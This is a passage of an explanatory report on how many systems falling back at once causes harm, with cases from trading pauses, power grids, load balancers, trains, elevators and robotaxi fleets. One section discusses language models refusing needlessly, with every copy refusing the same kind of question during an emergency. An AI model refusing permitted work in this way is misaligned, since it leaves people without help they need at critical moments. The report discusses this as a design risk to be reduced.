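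Frequentis Comsoft agreed in hindsight that the backup should have been designed not to receive data that had already stopped the main system. Likewise, a second copy of an AI model is a poor backup when the input caused the failure. A different model would help more, although different models share many errors. The input that causes a failure is also harder to isolate in some AI systems. Staff can remove a flight plan because it is a separate message, but smoke over a street appears in every image from a car's cameras.

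### When stopping together helped: the 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. A simultaneous stop appears to have helped end the collapse, so the event is a useful test of the claim that simultaneous stops add harm.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used the exchange's transaction records to study what followed. The price fell by 5.1% in 13 minutes. Short-term traders normally buy from hurried sellers and sell again soon after, but their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start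 of the day.

At that moment, an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It was meant to interrupt chains of "stop orders", which are orders to sell automatically when the price falls to a chosen level and can push it down further. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. It then reopened the market with the same kind of auction it used each morning. The price steadied and rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

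Many trading firms' automated systems also paused separately when prices moved past preset limits, according to the joint report by the two American market regulators. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together the pauses left sellers of individual shares with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The shares and funds involved were still falling after the E-mini had begun to recover.

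The firms' separate pauses took buyers out of the market while sell orders kept arriving. A firm that came back early risked being the only buyer for everyone who wanted to sell, so each had a reason to wait for the others. The exchange's pause held back both buyers and sellers, and reopening with an auction removed the reason to wait by letting everyone return together. The pause itself did little harm, because very few people need to trade a futures contract within a particular five seconds. The claim about simultaneous fallback applies when people need the service at that moment, so it doesn't cover this case.

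The evidence that the pause helped comes from one event, and prices might have recovered without the pause. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing orders, but it has an interest in defending its own safeguard. The futures industry association FIA reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders stayed much lower than before.

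Separate withdrawals also explain the fall in shares better than the fall in futures. In the published version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders in E-mini futures traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the previous three days, but slower market makers did not. The earlier version attributes part of the damage to high-frequency traders that took the last remaining buy orders ahead of slower sellers. It recommends short pauses with coordinated reopenings, because they stop this race and give buyers time to return.

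Other services can copy the pause only if they can also hold back demand. Air traffic managers did this in 2023 by keeping aircraft on the ground, which was safe but left passengers waiting for hours. If every robotaxi stops, the ambulances behind them still need to get through, and patients keep arriving when a triage program stops. AI trading agents are the closest match because an exchange can pause them all at once.

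### Refusals by language models and agents

The developer of a language model makes a similar choice when deciding how readily the model should refuse. In its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic regards the risks of excessive caution as just as real as those of doing harm, and asks the model to weigh the two in most cases. The exceptions are a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. When a life is at risk, Anthropic wants Claude to direct people to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if a business customer has otherwise restricted what Claude may discuss. This is a fail-degraded refusal, because the user still gets the most urgent part of the service.

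Anthropic also notes in the constitution that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound. This applies to unnecessary refusals too, for example if every copy refuses the same kind of question during a flood.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. According to THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

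The two positions overlap. Anthropic also wants its models to report that they can't do a task rather than get around a safeguard, and not to resist people who try to stop or correct them. Microsoft prefers a failed task to a broken rule, but that does not settle how cautious a model should be when no rule forbids the request.

In the decision rule, an absolute prohibition amounts to setting $A$ so high that no harm from stopping can exceed it. This makes sense when developers don't trust a model's estimate of the risk, or when a user might invent an emergency to persuade the model to drop a safeguard. But in a real emergency, every copy may fail the same tasks at once.

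Suppose agents in many hospitals need a pharmacist's approval to change a prescription. If a network outage cuts off the pharmacists, all the agents stop. Hospitals could prepare by letting an on-site doctor approve changes once the pharmacist has been unreachable for ten minutes. The agents would still follow a rule that people had written, and patients would still get their medicine.

An agent that fails can also leave a task half done, as in the earlier example of the canceled flight. It should therefore check its instructions and permissions before its first irreversible step. If it has to stop later, it should leave a record that lets a person finish or undo the work.

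### Defaults for four services

The best default for a payment depends on the amount. When a shop's card terminal cannot reach the bank, it can refuse the purchase or fail open, which means accepting the purchase without the bank's check. If the shop accepts no more than $50 at a time and 2% of these payments turn out to be worthless, it loses at most $1 per purchase on average, which is a small price for letting people buy food during a blackout. A large transfer has no such limit on the loss and can usually wait.

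The table lists defaults for the other services, based on the same reasoning. Each default has an exception, because in a crisis, continuing can be more dangerous than stopping many systems at once.

| Service | Default | Why | When to stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving vehicle | Fail-degraded: drive slowly to a place where it blocks nobody, then park | A car stopped in a lane can delay an ambulance or cause a collision, but it seldom needs to finish its trip | It cannot detect obstacles, steer or brake reliably |
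| Power control | Fail-operational: ride through short disturbances and keep controlling the supply | One disconnection can cause others, and most customers have no substitute | Continuing would endanger people or destroy equipment |
| Triage advice | Fail-degraded: send unclear cases to nurses, but keep directing obvious emergencies to an ambulance | Wrong advice can kill, but nurses cannot take every case at once | It can no longer tell urgent cases from minor ones |
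| Payments | Fail-degraded: accept small purchases and hold large transfers | People need essentials in an emergency, and a cap limits the loss from each mistake | The bank's own records may be wrong, so each payment could add to the error |

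## Designing fallbacks that do not all fire together

Designers have several ways to make simultaneous fallback less likely. Waymo has reported sharing information about an outage with its whole robotaxi fleet and taking cars off the road before bad weather. The other methods come mainly from power grids and large websites, and most have only been proposed for AI.

### Tolerating short disturbances

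Ride-through usually has a time limit, after which the system may fall back. The rules for solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels for the grid, now require ride-through, but they once required inverters to disconnect during a disturbance.

German rules used to require small solar installations to disconnect as soon as the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 Hz, just over the normal 50. This hardly mattered while solar power was rare. By 2011, installations with this limit could produce several times the roughly 3 GW that continental Europe kept in reserve for sudden losses. A slight excess of power on a sunny day could have turned into a severe shortage within moments. Germany had more than 300,000 installations refitted, and newer inverters lower their output gradually between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz.

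An inverter can also react too quickly to a bad measurement. In August 2016, a wildfire in Southern California caused short circuits on power lines, and nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped supplying the grid. NERC found that inverters producing about 700 MW had miscalculated the frequency as below 57 Hz because the voltage was distorted, and had disconnected almost at once. A slightly longer measurement would have shown that the real frequency had barely moved from 60 Hz.

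The 2018 version of IEEE 1547, the American standard for generators on local networks, sets the minimum time a generator must keep operating during a voltage dip, depending on the dip's depth. In the most demanding category, an inverter must keep operating for 20 seconds at 70% to 88% of normal voltage, and for 10 seconds at 50% to 70%. The standard also uses hysteresis, which means separate thresholds for disconnecting and reconnecting. An inverter can run indefinitely at 88% to 110% of normal voltage, but after disconnecting it may reconnect only at about 92% to 105%. Without that gap, a voltage hovering near 88% could make the inverter switch on and off repeatedly.

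ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has proposed similar rules for large electronic loads such as data centers and cryptocurrency mines. A data center could use its batteries during a deep voltage dip but would have to draw power from the grid again within about a second of recovery. A time limit for each dip would not have kept the Virginia data centers connected in 2024, because their controls reacted to the number of dips. Ride-through rules therefore need to cover repeated disturbances as well as long ones.

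An AI system could use the same two techniques. For example, a triage program might start passing all its cases to nurses when its average risk score rises above 0.3, and resume only when the score falls below 0.2. A robotaxi could ignore a network dropout of a few seconds if it doesn't need the network to drive. But how long it can wait depends on what it has lost. At 50 km/h a car travels about 28 meters in two seconds, which is too far to drive without working sensors.

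Ride-through doesn't help if the disturbance outlasts the time limit. If every car tolerates a lost connection for 30 seconds, a longer outage stops the whole fleet at once. A dark traffic signal usually stays dark for much longer than a car could reasonably wait.

Hysteresis can also keep too many systems out of service. In the earlier example of normally distributed risk scores, a rise of 2.9 standard deviations made 60% of the fleet abstain. Suppose the crisis eases until the rise is only one standard deviation, and the systems' ranking by risk score does not change. With a single threshold, 5% of the fleet would still be abstaining. If systems may return only when their scores are one standard deviation below the threshold, 26% would still be abstaining. A designer has to weigh the extra abstentions against the harm from repeated switching.

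### Checking the fleet before removing one system

Large websites use load balancers, programs that divide incoming requests among many servers. A load balancer regularly runs a health check on each server and stops sending requests to any that fail. This works well when one server breaks, but it can bring down a site when many fail their checks together.

Suppose ten servers share 700 requests a second, and each can handle 100. If three fail their checks and are removed, the other seven are at their limit. If a fourth is removed, the remaining six each receive about 117 requests a second, so they slow down and start to fail their own checks, which makes further removals more likely.

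To prevent this, some load balancers fail open when too many servers fail. Envoy, a widely used open-source load balancer, ignores health checks and sends traffic to every server when the share of available servers falls below a threshold, 50% by default (Envoy, *Panic threshold*). Operators can instead configure it to send traffic to none, which relieves the servers but refuses every user. AWS's *Health checks for Application Load Balancer target groups* describes a more cautious rule, under which the load balancer fails open only when all servers in all its zones have failed.

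Envoy's default threshold would take effect too late in the ten-server example, because six servers are already overloaded and 60% is still above it. A threshold just above 60% would make Envoy fail open at that point. In general, the threshold should depend on how much spare capacity the fleet has.

Whether failing open helps depends on whether the health checks are right. Suppose six of the ten servers fail their checks:

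| | The six servers still work | The six servers are dead |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open: use all ten | 700 requests served | 280 served |
| Trust the checks: use four | At most 400 served | At most 400 served |

Failing open serves more requests on average unless the six are more than about 71% likely to be dead. The case for failing open is stronger if the other four would collapse under the extra load.

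Health checks are especially likely to mislead when they depend on something all the servers share. Cloudsoft's *Consequences of bad health checks in AWS Application Load Balancer* describes a site whose health checks required an answer from the database. When the database became overloaded and answered too slowly, the load balancer removed working application servers. The site went down for a few minutes, the load on the database fell to zero, the checks passed again, and the cycle repeated. Nobody received an alert, because the monitoring system paged staff only after 15 minutes of downtime. The first fix was to the health check. Failing open would have kept the application servers in use, but the database would still have been overloaded.

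### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook's services disappeared from the internet for about six hours. According to the company's account, engineers doing routine maintenance ran a command that accidentally disconnected the network between its data centers. A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug.

Facebook's name servers, which tell browsers where to find its sites, were in smaller facilities around the world. Each server announced its location to the rest of the internet but was designed to withdraw the announcement if it could not reach the data centers, so that users would go to another location that still worked. In the outage, every location lost its connection, so all the name servers withdrew their announcements and nobody could reach them, even though they were still running.

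Each server had correctly detected that its connection was down. The design failed because withdrawing a server helps only when users have a better one to use. A server that has lost its connection cannot easily check whether the others are still available, so the designers would have had to choose in advance a few servers that never withdraw.

Keeping some name servers running would not have restored Facebook, since the data centers would still have been unreachable. But it might have sped up the repair, because losing the name servers also broke many of the internal tools that engineers normally use to investigate an outage. A robotaxi faces a similar problem when it loses contact with its operator. It can pull out of traffic to let other vehicles pass, but if hundreds of cars do the same, they may fill the available parking spaces. An operator could reserve spaces in advance, much as Facebook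 could have kept some name servers running.

### When a widespread alarm is true

When a mass alarm has a real cause, failing open may keep a whole fleet running despite the fault. Lazovskiy (2023) described a small example in *All cluster endpoints are active despite health checks*. Lazovskiy used Envoy in front of a group of database servers, where the main server passed its health check and the standbys did not. The health checks were correct, but Envoy kept sending traffic to servers that had failed them, even after Lazovskiy shut down the database on one of them. Another user suggested that Envoy's panic threshold, a safeguard, had overridden the checks, and advised setting it to zero.

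A broken server can also do more damage than the table suggests. Cui explains in *Amazon Builders' Library in focus 6 implementing health checks* that many load balancers favor the server with the fewest requests in progress. A server that instantly rejects every request looks idle, so it receives more requests than a working one.

Failing open is even riskier for an AI system, because a faulty model may give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Suppose the ten servers in the same example run copies of a triage model, and six flag their inputs as unfamiliar. If a wrong answer does $w$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, failing open is better only when the chance that the six are faulty is below $0.71/(1+w)$. With $w = 5$, this threshold is about 12%. So a rule that is usually sensible for web pages would often be wrong for medical advice.

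The operator can reduce the risk by keeping a limited service running instead of shutting down completely. For example, the triage program could keep directing obvious emergencies to an ambulance while nurses review a sample of the other flagged cases. If the program was right about nearly all of the sample, the operator could restore the rest of the service. For robotaxis, a fleet-wide check could discourage further stops in a crowded district, but it should never prevent a car that can't detect obstacles from braking.

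Fail-open checks are routine for servers. Overriding an AI system's own uncertainty in the same way appears to be untested, and experience with servers is a poor guide to how well it would work.

### Staggering the stops

When many systems have to fall back, random delays can keep them from doing so at the same moment. If 600 cars request help at once and 70 remote operators each spend a minute on a request, the last car waits almost nine minutes. If each car instead delays its request by a random time up to ten minutes, about 60 requests arrive each minute and few have to queue.

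But the delay helps only if the cars can do something useful while they wait, such as driving around the difficult junction. A car already stopped in the junction gains nothing by asking for help later. If the danger is real, about half the fleet is still exposed to it after five minutes. Random delays therefore suit requests for advice, software restarts and trips back to the depot better than emergency braking.

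Designers can also give each system a slightly different threshold. This works well when all the systems measure the same thing, as solar inverters do. In Germany, some older inverters could not reduce their output gradually, so the new rules allowed different cut-off frequencies for them. If 1,000 inverters have cut-off frequencies spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.2 Hz, about 100 disconnect when the frequency reaches 50.3 Hz, instead of all 1,000. Losing those 100 reduces the excess power, which may stop the frequency from rising further.

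Varied thresholds help much less when the systems' scores already differ. In the example of normally distributed risk scores, every system abstained above 2.65 standard deviations. If the thresholds instead vary around 2.65 with a standard deviation of 1, the share abstaining in the worst crisis falls only from 60% to 57%. The share rises from 5% to 12% in a mild crisis and from 0.4% to 3% on ordinary days. The systems with the lowest thresholds abstain over small changes, while the worst crisis still pushes most systems' scores above their thresholds.

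Varying the thresholds might suit language models whose stated confidence hardly varies between questions, since they otherwise tend to answer or abstain together. But it also makes safety uneven, because a passenger in a car with a lenient threshold takes more risk than one in a car with a strict threshold, without having chosen to. If the operator sets every threshold at the accepted limit or stricter, the variation can only make some cars more cautious than necessary.

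### Using different models

Running two models instead of one limits how many systems a single fault can stop. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of failing completely in a crisis. A fleet of 1,000 systems that all run the same model has a 1% chance of stopping altogether. If half the fleet uses a second, independent model, there is about a 2% chance that 500 systems stop and a 0.01% chance that all of them do. The average number of systems that stop is the same, but if harm grows with the square of the number that stop together, the second model cuts expected harm roughly in half.

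Real models are not independent, so the benefit would be smaller. The second model may also be worse. If it causes more accidents on ordinary days, the operator accepts those accidents in exchange for fewer mass stops, and whoever gets the worse model bears more of the risk.

Each model also needs its own evidence of safety, so a company that splits the same amount of driving between two models learns less about each. Waymo had driven more than 100 million fully autonomous miles by December 2025. Suppose a certain kind of crash happens once every 10 million miles. A company that drives 100 million miles with one model would expect ten such crashes, with a standard deviation of about 3, or 32% of the average. If it splits the miles evenly between two models, it would expect five for each, with a standard deviation of about 2, or 45% of the average.

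Staggering updates is an easier way to get some diversity. AWS avoids changing several of its Availability Zones at once, and the zones have separate power and networks and are a meaningful distance apart. A faulty update should therefore reach only one zone before engineers notice. An AI vendor could similarly introduce a new refusal policy to a few customers first. Staggering protects against a bad update but not against an earthquake that confuses both the old and new versions, and it delays updates that every system needs urgently.

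Waymo's experience shows the drawback of running the same software in every car. In May 2026, the company stopped all its U.S. freeway rides while it worked on how its software handled construction zones (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). Passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami lost freeway routes at the same time. This was a decision by people rather than a case of the cars abstaining. A second driving model might have kept some routes open, but only if it handled construction zones better.

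### Giving systems the context to decide alone

Remote staff can become a bottleneck because each car has to ask them separately about the same event. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo told the CPUC that it could now mark a region as blacked out. A dark traffic signal might mean a power cut, a local fault or an obstructed view. In a marked region, a power cut is the most likely explanation, so cars can treat the junction as a four-way stop and ask for confirmation less often.

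This lowers $q$ in the formula $n \times e \times q$, the chance that a car exposed to the blackout stops. Suppose cars normally request help at 20% of dark signals, and the mark cuts this to 5%. The same staff could then handle four times as many crossings. These percentages are invented, because Waymo's filing gives no figure for the reduction. The company also said it cannot always tell whether a car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop by hand, so some requests may have been unnecessary.

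Waymo also added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. An alert at 5:05 p.m. on the day of the blackout could have let the company suspend its service up to 50 minutes sooner. It would not have helped the firefighters who found a Waymo car in their way at 2:20, because requests were still at a normal level then.

The regional mark is also a new shared dependency for the fleet. If someone draws the boundary too widely or forgets to remove the mark when power returns, many cars may become more decisive in the wrong places. A driver approaching on a green light would not expect a robotaxi to treat the junction as a four-way stop. The cars should therefore rely on the mark only where they cannot see a working signal, and the mark should expire unless staff renew it.

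Both changes address power cuts, but the next mass stop may have another cause. ABC7 San Francisco reported that many people in the area lost cell service on July 4, 2026, when Waymo cars became stranded after the fireworks. Koopman pointed out that cars without a connection cannot get help. Neither a blackout mark nor an alert on dark-signal requests would have helped much in that case.

A system that can work without a connection avoids part of this problem. Engineers call a system statically stable if it keeps working on data it already holds when something it depends on fails. In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Gabrielson gives the example of the security credentials that programs need to use Amazon's services. Amazon sends new credentials to every machine in advance, and they remain valid for many hours. If the delivery system fails, the programs need no fallback because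 they can continue with the credentials they have.

AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* describes how a service can stay usable when its main database is unavailable. The service can read from copies and store new entries in a queue until the database returns, though users may see slightly old data.

A robotaxi could likewise carry a recent map, a rule for dark signals and a list of places to park. It could also be programmed to act if nobody answers within a minute, for example by turning away from the junction when the way is clear. A clinic could keep a smaller triage model on its own computers for when its internet connection fails.

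Stored data becomes less reliable with age, and an earthquake can make a map wrong immediately. Expiry times can also cause machines to stop together. If every machine receives a six-hour credential at noon and the delivery system then fails, they all stop at 6 p.m. Staggered deliveries would spread out the expiry times. Longer-lasting credentials would give engineers more time to fix the delivery system, but would also give an attacker more time to use a stolen credential.

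### Withdrawing before the emergency

An operator that foresees an emergency can reduce the number of systems exposed to it. On November 18, 2026, Waymo paused all Bay Area service during heavy flooding. The company said it had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before the pause, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

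Local reporting shows that any earlier reduction did not prevent trouble. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped on Oak Street at about 10:20, blocking one of the few lanes still open. Other Waymo cars had apparently stalled on the same street. At about the same time, a passenger, Edward Frazer, wrote that he had been in a car for an hour and a half and that it had pulled over more than ten times. He said he could no longer reach support, which he guessed was receiving too many calls.

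These reports don't contradict Waymo's claim. A smaller fleet may well have meant fewer stalled cars, but Focal News doesn't report how many cars Waymo withdrew, so the effect is impossible to estimate. Reducing the fleet also doesn't change where the remaining cars stop, and a single car in the last passable lane can do a lot of harm. On Frazer's trip, the car might also have done better to end the trip somewhere safe after several flooded streets than to keep starting again.

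Waymo acted earlier the following week, announcing on Sunday, November 22, that it would pause service from 4 a.m. on Monday because of forecast storms and unusually high tides (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). It had also paused in Texas in May ahead of forecast storms (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*, 2026). In an earlier Bay Area storm, it had waited for a flash flood warning before pausing (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*).

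A planned withdrawal is still a simultaneous fallback, but the cars are parked and the staff are not yet overloaded. The main drawback is lost service. In November, city officials asked people to avoid nonessential travel during the storms, which probably reduced demand. But the mayor also advised residents to use Monday for errands and holiday travel, and by then Waymo had already paused. If Waymo had paused later on Monday, it might have served more of those passengers, at the risk of having cars on the road if the storm arrived early.

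In the earlier example, a stop by 600 cars did 6,300 units of harm. If withdrawing the cars in advance does 600 units of harm through lost trips, it is worthwhile when the chance of a mass stop is above about 10%. Depots that can receive 150 cars an hour need four hours to take in all 600, so the operator might withdraw the cars in the most flood-prone streets first. Early withdrawal suits storms and planned events, but not earthquakes, which give almost no warning.

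### Using the fallback every day

Gabrielson argues that companies should avoid separate emergency modes when possible. Such a mode may go unused for months or years, so its faults stay hidden until something else has gone wrong. By then, the engineers who wrote it may have forgotten how it works. He accepts that some fallbacks are necessary. If an airport's display boards fail, staff have to write flight information on whiteboards, which are hard to read and keep up to date.

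Amazon prefers to make the main system more reliable, or to let the program that sent a request handle the failure. When it needs a second method, it runs both all the time and may choose between their answers at random. If one method fails, the other is already in regular use.

Suppose a fallback contains a fault that appears once in 100 uses. If emergencies trigger the fallback twice a year, the fault will take 50 years to appear on average. If the service instead sends 1% of its 10,000 daily requests through the fallback, the fault will appear about once a day, when engineers have time to fix it.

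An AI operator could practice its fallback on low-risk cases. A triage program might send a random 2% of routine cases to nurses, so that staff practice the handover and managers learn how long it takes. But a fallback that is worse than the main system does some harm every time an operator uses it. A robotaxi company should use a test track to practice stopping in a busy lane, because practicing on a public road would be reckless.

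Using a fallback regularly on a small scale can also give false confidence. Waymo's confirmation process worked during smaller outages, when its operators could presumably keep up. Amazon's 2001 outage likewise happened only when many caches failed together. Everyday use can reveal faults in one system's fallback but may not reveal a queue that forms only when hundreds of systems fall back at once.

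Gabrielson's solution for computers is to keep the amount of work constant. If a program always sends the same request to three servers and needs only two answers, the failure of one server creates no extra requests. A clinic could copy this by employing enough nurses to review 100 cases an hour. On an ordinary day, the clinic's program might flag 50 cases an hour and fill the other 50 places with routine quality checks. If an emergency doubled the flagged cases, they would replace the quality checks and the nurses' workload would stay the same. The clinic would pay for the extra nurses all year, though, and a larger emergency could still overwhelm them.

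## Restarting systems that stopped together

A mass stop can last far longer than the event that triggered it. If a technician must visit each system before it can run again, a disturbance of a few seconds can cause a stop that lasts until every visit is finished.

### The British train lock-out of August 9, 2019

At 4:52 p.m. on August 9, 2019, lightning struck a power line in Cambridgeshire, and Britain's grid lost at least 2,000 MW of generation almost at once. The grid operator had a little over 1,000 MW in reserve (Energy Emergencies Executive Committee, *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, 2020), so the frequency fell from its normal 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz. Automatic equipment disconnected more than a million customers to stop the fall, and all of them had power again within 45 minutes.

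The trains took longer to recover. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) describes what happened to them. The frequency stayed below 49 Hz for about 33 seconds, and most trains kept running. But within 200 milliseconds of the frequency falling below that level, protective software shut down 29 Siemens-built trains operated by Govia Thameslink Railway. This left each train on battery power, which could run some on-board systems but not the motors.

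Drivers tried to restart the trains and failed. Once the operator's control room had diagnosed the shutdown, it told drivers by radio to carry out a battery reset. This freed 7 trains. The other 22 were in a permanent lock-out, which only a technician with a laptop could clear. Eighteen technicians set out immediately and more joined them over the next hour, but some trains had stopped in places that were hard to reach. The stopped trains also trapped two others of a different type.

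The regulator attributes most passengers' long delays to the permanent lock-outs. It says that full service returned within 24 hours, while the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee says that major delays continued into Sunday, two days after the lightning strike.

The regulator's own figures also conflict. In its detailed account, 22 trains needed a technician and drivers reset 7, for a total of 29 besides the two trapped trains. But its conclusion gives 30 as the number that needed a technician. Passengers had to evacuate 30 trains according to the detailed account and 23 according to the conclusion. The detailed figures for the lock-out add up, so they are probably more accurate.

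### Why the newer software needed a technician

The 29 trains ran two versions of the same software because Siemens was partway through an update. Both versions shut the train down below 49 Hz, but drivers could clear the lock-out only on trains with the older version.

Siemens had made this change for safety. A battery reset cleared many kinds of lock-out, and the driver might not know which kind had occurred. Most were harmless, but some protected against damaged parts that could start a fire or electrocute someone if the power came back on. Siemens therefore listed the conditions that a reset could make worse, including low supply frequency, and the new version locked the train out under those conditions until a technician had found the cause.

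The regulator understands that the frequency limit exists because a train's power converter can interfere with signaling circuits when the supply is outside its normal range. That danger ends when the frequency recovers, so the train could safely restart by itself. Siemens told the regulator that the original design shut down the converter below 49 Hz and restarted it automatically above 49.5 Hz. The grid's frequency was back to normal within five minutes, so trains that followed this design would have lost power for less than five minutes.

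The regulator found that most permanent lock-outs come from a problem on one train, which is unlikely to occur on many trains at once. But the supply frequency affects every train, and trains with the same software respond to it in the same way. The designers apparently gave no weight to the disruption that many simultaneous lock-outs could cause. Siemens accepted that a temporary drop in frequency should not have caused a permanent lock-out. The regulator called for a software patch and a check of every other condition that triggers one.

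The trains might not have stopped if they had stayed connected through the drop in grid frequency. The applicable standard allows for supply frequencies down to 47 Hz, and the grid fell only to 48.8 Hz, but a note to the standard lets trains disconnect below 49 Hz. The regulator had found no breach of the rules when it published its report. To use the range below 49 Hz, Siemens would have had to show that the converter did not disturb the signals at those frequencies.

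Going back to the older software would not have been a good solution either, because it let one reset clear dangerous and harmless lock-outs alike. A selective reset could have let drivers clear a lock-out caused by the power supply while leaving one caused by a damaged part for a technician. The software could evidently distinguish these conditions, since Siemens had chosen them one by one.

### Elevators after earthquakes in Japan

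Restarting an elevator as soon as an earthquake ends is riskier than restarting a train when the frequency recovers, because an earthquake can damage an elevator, while a brief drop in frequency doesn't damage a train. Japanese law requires elevators to have a control device that responds to an earthquake so that passengers can get out quickly. Many elevators then stay out of service until a technician inspects them.

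Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (2020), in *エレベーターの地震対策の取組みについて*, a report on earthquake measures for elevators, gives figures for the 2018 Osaka earthquake. The ministry also published figures for a 2021 earthquake in Chiba, near Tokyo, which cover only the five largest maintenance companies:

| | Osaka, June 18, 2018 | Chiba, October 7, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Elevators that stopped | About 63,000 | 77,856 |
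| Elevators with people trapped inside | 346 | 25 |
| Cases of faults or damage | 729 | 38 |
| Faults per 1,000 stopped elevators | About 12 | About 0.5 |

Neither earthquake caused an elevator accident that injured anyone. Even if every fault was in a different elevator, almost 99% of the elevators that stopped in Osaka and more than 99.9% of those that stopped in Chiba had no recorded fault. Stopping them was still reasonable, because nobody knew at the time which ones the shaking had damaged. But technicians must have spent most of their inspections on elevators that were fine.

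The safety equipment also caused most of the 25 cases of trapped passengers in Chiba. Door switches that opened for a moment caused 10, seismometers that detected strong shaking caused 7, and devices such as overspeed switches caused 5. Like a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane, an elevator that stops between floors is a problem mainly because of where it stops.

An earthquake can also slow the technicians. In a 2019 letter to prefectural officials, the ministry wrote that jammed phone lines, halted public transit and heavy traffic had delayed some rescues and restarts after the Osaka earthquake. It expected longer delays if a large earthquake struck Tokyo directly. A 2023 report on a ministry-funded project forecast that such an earthquake could trap as many as 17,000 people.

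In a 2006 report, a council that advises the ministry had already listed slow rescues and slow restarts among the problems after an earlier Chiba earthquake.

The project reported in 2023 looked at ways to make fewer visits necessary. One is a function that restarts elevators that stop with people inside. Another lets an elevator inspect itself and then return to provisional service. The researchers wanted to make both usable in more situations by combining data from the elevator and the building.

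The Osaka figures give an idea of how many technician visits self-inspection could save. Suppose it had correctly cleared 90% of the undamaged elevators and wrongly cleared 5% of the damaged ones (both percentages are invented). Technicians would have had about 7,000 elevators to visit instead of 63,000, but about 36 damaged elevators would have gone back to carrying passengers. Running elevators at low speed during provisional service could make such mistakes less harmful.

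### How long a restart takes

Suppose 600 robotaxis have stopped and each needs a visit. With 20 crews and 30 minutes per car, the work takes 15 hours. If 90% of the cars can restart themselves, the crews have only 60 to visit, and they finish in 1.5 hours. More generally, the time is

$$T = \frac{n\,(1-a)\,(t+d)}{c},$$

where $n$ is the number of stopped systems, $a$ is the share that restart without a visit, $t$ is the time each visit takes, $d$ is the travel time between visits, and $c$ is the number of crews.

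Doubling the number of crews halves the time, while raising $a$ from 0% to 90% cuts it by 90%. So unless extra crews are very cheap, an operator should first try to reduce the number of systems that need a visit. A value of 90% is plausible for robotaxis, since staff in San Francisco had to retrieve a car after only about 4% of the stops. But $a$ depends on the cause, and it could be close to zero in an outage that also disables the self-restart function.

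Travel can take as long as the repair. If crews need 30 minutes to get from one car to the next through blocked streets, the 15 hours become 30, and the 1.5 hours become 3. Travel probably caused much of the delay in Britain. Eighteen technicians could have reset 22 trains in two half-hour rounds if the trains had all been in a depot.

The formula treats $d$ as constant, but each car a crew removes may make the next one easier to reach. Cars can also become harder to reach if other traffic fills the streets while crews are working, and the number of cars needing a visit can grow.

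### Waymo's dead batteries on July 4, 2026

More than 100,000 people came to northern San Francisco on July 4, 2026, to see fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, and dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic. Waymo said many of the cars drove away once the congestion cleared, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). Others ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow, but Waymo declined to say how many.

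The cars with enough charge needed no reset, because they could leave as soon as there was room. The others ran too low on charge while they waited, so a temporary stop became one that needed a crew, much as the newer software had done to the British trains. Waymo staff and the fire department took several hours to get through the traffic jam and clear the cars, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

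*Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes a long line of the stopped cars blocking Edie Road, which connects to a roundabout in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Uber told city officials that a few blocked roads can affect the whole network where there are few ways in and out. Uber competes with Waymo and had a reason to blame it, but the general point is sound. Crowds also contributed to the gridlock. A director at the city's transport agency told KQED that the transport system could not handle so many visitors.

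*Executive Director's Report* (Chang, 2026) summarizes a letter in which the mayor told the state that Waymo and the city had coordinated before the event. Even so, not every car stayed charged.

With no self-restart and an hour per car, including travel, the 20 crews clear the 600 cars in 30 hours. If every battery lasts two hours and a car with a dead battery takes two hours to tow, including travel, worsening extends the stop to 58 hours. The crews free 40 cars in the first two hours, then spend another 56 hours towing the remaining 560.

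Operators can give themselves more time. If a stationary car uses 3 kW to run its computers, sensors and air conditioning, it can wait two hours on 6 kWh of charge and five hours on 15 kWh. An operator could therefore send only well-charged cars to a crowded event, or have waiting cars turn off equipment they don't need. But a car that has turned off too much might not be able to move aside for an ambulance. A car with a low battery would often do better to leave early and park somewhere out of the way.

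### Automatic, remote or on-site reset

The faster a reset is, the less chance anyone has to notice a real fault before power or control returns:

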